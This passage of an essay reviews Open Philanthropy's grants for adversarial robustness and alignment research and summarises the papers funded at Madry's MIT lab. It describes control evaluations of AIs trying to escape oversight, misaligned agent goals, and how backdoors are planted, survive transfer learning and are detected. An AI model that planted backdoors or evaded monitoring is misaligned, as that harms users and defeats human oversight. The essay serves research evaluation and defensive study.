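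Bethge's grant followed in early 2023 and brought Tübingen's total for robustness to $1,465,000, slightly more than MIT's but split among three researchers. Open Philanthropy also recommended $170,000 for Xiangyu Zhang at Purdue to make language models more robust against attacks. The two renewals and the grants to Xiao, Bethge and Zhang totaled $1,402,235, a little less than Madry's lab received in one grant.

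### The 2021 call for alignment proposals

By the end of 2021 Open Philanthropy was asking academics for a different kind of research. Asya Bergal posted *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (abergal, 2021), a call for proposals, on 28 October. It offered up to $1 million over as much as two years for work on any of four topics:

- measuring and forecasting risks, such as a system exploiting flaws in its reward
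- helping people give good feedback on tasks that are too difficult or time-consuming for them to judge
- interpretability, which means working out how neural networks produce their outputs
- making AI systems truthful and honest

Adversarial robustness was not among them. Beckstead and Bergal, who wrote the section on risks, worried mainly that systems more capable than people would acquire the wrong objectives and seek power. A system might behave well in training, then competently pursue a different goal in an unfamiliar situation. It might even behave well in training so that developers would release it.

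Robustness research overlaps with this concern, because both deal with inputs that differ from the training data. But making a model resistant to attack does not correct a wrong goal, and an applicant seeking money to improve a CIFAR-10 score would have struggled to explain how that would help. The call required such an explanation, and Open Philanthropy promised to examine it critically. The call also required progress reports every six months and ruled out renewals, although Open Philanthropy might invite outstanding grantees to apply for larger grants.

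The omission doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in robustness. It had just committed more than $5 million to the subject, mostly for three years, so another call might have seemed unnecessary. Beckstead had investigated the grants to Brendel and Xie. He and Bergal also warned that their account of the risks might not represent the views of Open Philanthropy as a whole.

But Open Philanthropy awarded much more money through the call than through the robustness programme. *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $14,459,002 in April 2022. Another version of the page, which also names Surya Ganguli of Stanford, gives $15,700,072. Either figure is nearly three times the total for the twelve robustness grants.

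Most of the named recipients were at universities, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, and none was among the twelve robustness researchers. Open Philanthropy was still funding professors, but different ones, who studied problems closer to its own concerns. It also chose to give further support to David Bau of Northeastern University, who received money for interpretability in 2022 and later got another $562,128 over two years to study language models.

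### Adversarial machine learning in the 2025 call

Three years later, Open Philanthropy again listed adversarial research first. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it said it expected to spend about $40 million in five months on 21 research areas, grouped into five clusters starting with "Adversarial machine learning". The order may not have been a ranking, but Open Philanthropy also starred its favourite topics, and four of the eight were in this cluster. It cautioned that the list leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew well.

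Open Philanthropy justified the grant by writing that repeated attack and repair was necessary to ensure "a low probability of catastrophic failure". It had made the same argument about worst-case behaviour, less strongly, for its gift to Stanford.

By the 2025 call, however, the systems under attack were large language models and the agents that developers build from them. One starred topic was finding inputs that lead an agent to competently pursue a goal its developers had clearly tried to prevent. Open Philanthropy was particularly interested in inputs that might come up in ordinary use, without an attacker. This brought robustness research much closer to the concern about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives, which had shaped the 2021 call.

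In control evaluations, another starred topic, the possible adversary is the AI system itself. Researchers test whether a system trying to escape human oversight could get past the restrictions and monitoring around it. Open Philanthropy also starred work on backdoors, in which researchers plant a hidden trigger in a model and check whether standard safety methods detect or remove it. The fifth topic in the cluster, which had no star, was removing dangerous knowledge from a model completely.

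The starred topic most relevant to research like Madry's was "alternatives to adversarial training". Open Philanthropy wrote that the best current techniques, including adversarial training, had failed to produce agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. This is a harsher judgement than it had published before. But it concerns the goals of language-model agents, which the 2017 method was not designed to control, so it does not show that the earlier research failed at what it set out to do.

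Elsewhere in the call, Open Philanthropy starred an approach that might let developers learn how often a system is likely to fail without first finding an input that makes it fail. Researchers would use knowledge of a model's internal workings to estimate the probability of a dangerous output, even one too rare to turn up in random tests.

Open Philanthropy's interest in robustness concerned misuse as well as misaligned goals. Berger and Oehlsen placed adversarial robustness among the methods for keeping users away from dangerous capabilities, alongside defences against jailbreaks and tampering. Preventing misuse is closer to the original research on attackers than work on misaligned goals is.

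### Latent adversarial training and the Oxford grant

One of the alternatives that Open Philanthropy suggested, latent adversarial training, is a close relative of the original method. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. If h is the part of the model that produces one of these internal lists and g is the part that turns it into an output, the trainer can attack between them:

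```
minimise over θ:   E_(x,y)~D [ max_{δ ∈ S} L( g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y ) ]
```

Here x is a text, y is the desired response, and the other symbols mean what they did in the 2017 formula. The only real difference is that the attacker adds δ to the model's internal numbers instead of to pixels. Trainers can therefore again use gradients to search for the worst small change.

The search may find internal states that no actual text would produce. Training against them can waste effort and make the model perform worse on ordinary tasks or refuse too many requests.

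Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funding an attempt to fix this. According to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant to improve safety*, the project runs from March 2026 to July 2027, and Li and Gal are working with Stephen Casper of MIT, who has published earlier research on latent adversarial training. They plan to restrict the search to "reachable" states, which a real input could cause. Existing methods usually stay close to known harmful prompts. Li and Gal hope to search more widely, so that the model encounters unfamiliar kinds of attack in training without losing its general abilities.

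The Oxford grant is small beside Madry's, and tiny beside the funder's current budget. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder's commitments for technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It gave $160 million to a single new organisation, Resolution, more than a hundred times the MIT grant. The funder now plans partly for the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within a few years, and staff time is the main limit on its work. Both are reasons to fund a few large organisations rather than many separate professors.

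Professors still receive grants. Shortly before the Oxford award, Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Li and Gal's $371,000 covers about 17 months, or roughly $260,000 a year. That is more per year than any of the three-year robustness grants of 2021 except Madry's.

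## What the lab published with the money

Open Philanthropy and MIT do not appear to have published a report on the grant's results. The best available evidence is the acknowledgements in the lab's papers, where researchers normally thank their funders.

### Papers that name Open Philanthropy

At least a dozen of the lab's papers from 2021 to 2023 thank Open Philanthropy. One of them introduced datamodels, which predict a model's output from the examples it was trained on. The other eleven fall into four rough groups:

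- Attacks and defences: *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023).
- Finding and correcting the errors of image classifiers: *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021), *Combining Diverse Feature Priors* (2021), *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) and *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022).
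- Adapting a trained model to a new task: *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) and *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning* (2022).
- Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data: *ModelDiff* (2022) and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023).

A credit to Open Philanthropy doesn't prove that this grant supported a paper. *3DB* (2021), which describes software for testing image classifiers on computer-generated scenes, thanks the "Open Philanthropy Project AI Fellowship". That is a separate programme, so *3DB* is not on the list, but the name may also refer to the fellowship in some papers that thank "Open Philanthropy" without mentioning a fellowship. The lab did not credit Open Philanthropy in everything it wrote, though. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) credits the same awards from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US military research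 agency DARPA and the Air Force as many of the listed papers, but not Open Philanthropy.

Only three of the dozen papers are mainly about attacks, a small share for a grant described as supporting adversarial robustness. This would be unsurprising if Open Philanthropy gave Madry the same freedom it gave other grantees.

The paper closest to the grant's stated subject is *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*. It is about defending against an attacker who can change one small area of an image in any way, such as by putting a sticker on a road sign. The defence classifies many copies of the image, each with most of the picture hidden, and takes a vote. A small patch can affect only some of the votes, so if the winning margin is large enough, no patch of that size can change the result. Testing with PGD cannot provide this guarantee. By using vision transformers, a newer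 type of network, the researchers kept accuracy on unaltered images about the same as that of ordinary models. Their method ran up to about 100 times faster than earlier versions, but two to five times slower than a standard classifier.

Developers often take a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it to their own task. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* shows that a backdoor in the original model can survive this process. The researchers trained several types of network on ImageNet photographs containing a hidden backdoor trigger, then adapted them to clean CIFAR-10 images. The backdoor consistently survived when they retrained only the last layer. Retraining the whole network weakened it in most of the architectures.

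Ordinary biases also survived retraining. In one experiment, 80% of the young faces in the original training data were female and 80% of the old faces were male. The researchers retrained the model on a balanced set of faces to judge age, but it remained more sensitive to gender than a model that hadn't been trained on the skewed data. Clean data for the new task is therefore not enough to make an adapted model trustworthy.

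### Protecting photographs from AI editing

Salman and colleagues used adversarial examples defensively. Someone can download a stranger's photograph and use an image model to put that person in a compromising scene. The researchers proposed "immunizing" photographs before publication by making changes, too small to notice, that cause the model's edits to come out badly. They wanted to make malicious editing harder again for people without special skills, but did not expect to stop all of it, since people can also use Photoshop.

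They worked with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a model whose code and parameters anyone could download. It edits a photograph in three stages. An encoder turns the image into a compact list of numbers, the model repeatedly removes noise from such a list while following a written prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The two methods of protection interfere at different points:

```
encoder attack:     minimise over δ:   ‖ Enc(x + δ) − z_target ‖²
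diffusion attack:   minimise over δ:   ‖ f(x + δ) − x_target ‖²
```

Here x is the photograph, δ is the added change, Enc is the encoder and f is the whole editing process. The target x_target can be a plain grey image, and z_target can be the encoder's output for that image. In both cases the researchers ran PGD for 200 steps and limited the change in each pixel to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

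The encoder attack makes the photograph look like a grey square to the rest of the model, but the model still follows the prompt. When the researchers asked it to turn a picture of two men watching tennis into a wedding photo, it drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. The diffusion attack targets the final image, and when the researchers used it, the suits did not appear. It also takes much more computing power, because PGD has to trace each pixel's effect through every round of noise removal. Tracing every round exceeded the memory of a 40-gigabyte graphics processor, so the researchers traced only a few.

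To measure the effect of the protection, the researchers made 60 edits of various photographs with and without it and compared the results. FID is a distance between two sets of images, so a higher number means the protection changed the edits more. SSIM measures the similarity of two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

| Added to the photograph | FID | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of the same strength | 82.6 | 0.75 |
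| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

Both methods clearly had a larger effect than random noise. But noise itself had an FID of 82.6, and the researchers described those edits as almost identical to the unprotected ones, so an FID of that size doesn't indicate a large change here. Researchers normally calculate FID from thousands of images, and 60 is too few for the absolute values to mean much.

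The choice of "seed" also favoured the defence in this test. A seed sets the random numbers an image model starts from, and different seeds give different edits. The researchers found a seed that produced a realistic edit of the original photograph, then used the same seed on the protected version. This sensibly isolates the effect of the protection, but a malicious editor could try many seeds on the protected photograph and keep the best result.

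Salman and colleagues acknowledged two larger problems. First, cropping, rotating or filtering a protected photograph might remove the protection. They thought existing research on more durable adversarial changes could help, but nobody tried to remove the protection in the 60-edit test. Second, the protection may fail against later models. This problem seems to me harder to fix, because the owner has to choose the protection when publishing the photograph, while the attacker can wait for a better model. The researchers noted that similar schemes for keeping photographs out of facial recognition systems had already failed in this way.

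Their answer was that companies that develop image models would offer a service for protecting photographs, and would train each new model to respond to the protective changes already made to photographs. In effect, the companies would plant a backdoor in their own models for the public's benefit. The researchers suggested that governments might have to require this. Even then, someone with a downloadable model might be able to remove the backdoor with further training, so the proposal looks more promising for models that companies keep on their own servers.

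### Datamodels

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a trained model's output on one input from which training examples were used. Members of Madry's lab introduced the technique in 2022, and estimate a datamodel as follows:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data.
2. Train a separate model on each subset.
3. Record each model's output on the chosen input. This is often the margin, the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong one.
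4. Fit a weight for every training example, so that adding up the weights of the examples in a subset predicts the output.

In symbols, if S′ is a subset of the training data and f(z; S′) is the output on input z after training on S′, then

```
f(z; S′)  ≈  sum of w_z(i) over every training example i in S′
```

A large positive weight w_z(i) means that training on example i tends to help the model with z. The plain sum's predictions correlate well with the outputs of models that researchers retrain, which is surprising given how complicated neural network training is.

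*ModelDiff* used datamodels to compare two ways of training a network. In one case, models trained with less randomness relied more on rectangular shapes to recognise trucks. Adding a rectangular pattern to images raised the probability these models gave to "truck" by 7%, compared with 2% for models trained with more randomness. This continues the lab's 2019 research on patterns that classifiers use even though no one chose them.

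The main drawback is that an accurate datamodel may require training tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. Park and colleagues developed TRAK to avoid this. It approximates a trained network by a much simpler model, for which an existing statistical formula estimates the effect of removing one training example. To compare methods, the researchers trained models on random subsets of the training data and checked how well each method predicted the ranking of the models' outputs. On one image task and one language task, TRAK could match datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. It needs only a handful of trained models, so the researchers could also apply it to a language model with 300 million parameters.

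### Finding backdoors in training data

Khaddaj and colleagues used datamodels to look for backdoor attacks. In the simplest version, an attacker adds a small red square to 1% of the training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model works normally on ordinary images but classifies any image with a red square as a dog. The threat is realistic for models trained on internet data, for which earlier research had found that about 100 altered examples could be enough.

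Most defences look for planted images that differ from the rest. Khaddaj and colleagues argued that this cannot work in general, because a backdoor may be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cats and left the labels unchanged. Every altered image was a plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat, but adding a hat to other images made a model trained on this data more likely to predict "cat". An attacker may not need to alter the data at all, because a tennis ball already works as a trigger for models trained on the original ImageNet, as do deer antlers for models trained on CIFAR-10.

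A defender therefore has to assume something about the attack or the data. Some existing defences assume that planted examples look different inside the network, others that the trigger is small, and others that planted examples don't help the model classify clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Khaddaj and colleagues assumed instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They defined strength by how much one more example helps:

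```
strength of feature φ at k  =  g(k + 1) − g(k)
```

where g(k) is the average output on inputs with the feature when k training examples contain it. Their justification is that a successful backdoor must raise this output a great deal between no planted examples and all of them, so the strength must be high somewhere along the way. If some natural feature were even stronger, it would itself make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to flag the planted one first.

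Datamodels make it possible to estimate the strength of a feature without knowing what the feature is. For any group of training images, take the average weight that members have on one another and subtract the average weight that other images have on them. Suppose there are four images, of which A and B contain the trigger, with these weights:

| Output on | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Weight of D |
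|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For the group A and B, the members' weights average 0.9 and the others' average 0, so the strength is 0.9. The strength is 0.2 for C and D, and 0.15 for the mixed group A and C. The defender would flag A and B without looking at the pictures.

A set of 50,000 images has too many possible groups to check, so the researchers used a search that starts from a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this increases the total. They ran it 1,000 times for each of several group sizes and scored each image by how often it ended up in the final groups. They then removed the 10% of images with the highest scores and trained a new model on the rest.

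They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 in eight settings, training 100,000 models for each setting to estimate the datamodels. The planted images have wrong labels in "dirty-label" attacks but correct labels in "clean-label" attacks, so a person checking the labels would not notice the second kind. The table gives the share of test images that the final model classified correctly when every image contained the trigger. Inverse Self-Paced Learning (ISPL) and Spectral Signatures are older defences, and Madry co-authored Spectral Signatures in 2018.

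| Setting | Attack and share of data altered | No defence | Spectral Signatures | ISPL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.90% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
| 2 | Dirty-label, 5% | 12.92% | 13.63% | 85.82% | 83.13% |
| 3 | Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.57% | 78.22% | 85.57% | 84.11% |
| 4 | Dirty-label, 5% | 10.67% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| 5 | Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.58% | 85.41% | 85.89% | 83.72% |
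| 6 | Clean-label, 5% | 41.89% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| 7 | Simpler clean-label, 5% | 71.68% | 82.70% | 82.31% | 84.02% |
| 8 | Simpler clean-label, 10% | 52.08% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

ISPL beat the new method in the first six settings, by 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, and Spectral Signatures also beat it in settings 5 and 6. The new method was ahead in the last two, by more than 12 points in setting 8. Its models were 1.1 to 2.5 points less accurate than ISPL's on clean images in all eight settings. On average performance alone, the case for the new method depends mostly on setting 8. But the new method's worst result was 83.13%, compared with 71.27% for ISPL, and worst-case performance matters most if attackers can choose the setting.

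The assumption about strength failed at first in setting 2. A random half of the data still contained so many planted images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers fixed this by using random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. They could diagnose the failure because they knew which images they had planted, which a real defender would not know.

I find the argument in this paper more valuable than the defence. Anyone who claims to detect backdoors now has to state their assumptions, and an attacker can then test them. The defence is impractical for large models if it needs 100,000 training runs, although a less compute-intensive method such as TRAK might reduce that number.

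### What the grant added

The acknowledgements show that Open Philanthropy helped fund this research, but they don't show how much of it would have happened without the grant.

Madry already had substantial funding. When Tramèr and colleagues re-tested thirteen defences in early 2020, two NSF awards and a DARPA contract supported Madry's part of the work. That paper also acknowledges Open Philanthropy, but for the gift that supported Tramèr. Most of the later papers that acknowledge Open Philanthropy also list the same three awards. Google and the Sloan Foundation had supported the 2017 paper on adversarial training, and Google and Facebook fellowships supported some of the later papers. By 2023 a newer NSF award had replaced one of the original two, and MIT's computing cluster supported part of the work on both image editing and backdoors.

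Several funders shared the cost of each paper, and none of the papers breaks down the contributions by funder. The average of about $119,000 per paper ($1.43 million divided by a dozen papers) is therefore not very informative.

Some of the research would probably have happened anyway. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* appeared in May 2021, only about three months after the likely date of the award, so the researchers had probably done much of the work before the money arrived. The lab also completed a similar project, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, without crediting Open Philanthropy. But the grant was large enough to pay for several more students, and I would be surprised if the lab had produced just as much without it. I suspect the grant increased the amount of research more than it changed the direction, though there is little public evidence for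 this.

Madry began working at OpenAI during the grant's three-year term. In October 2023 OpenAI announced that he would lead its new Preparedness team, which was to assess catastrophic risks from the company's most capable models. He moved to a different research role there in July 2024. Whether or how his work at OpenAI affected the MIT grant is not public.

Open Philanthropy was also poorly placed to measure what its funding had added in 2021, because its impact evaluation work was on hold. Karnofsky attributed the pause to staff changes and a decision to put more effort into finding new causes to fund, and he expected the work to resume later.
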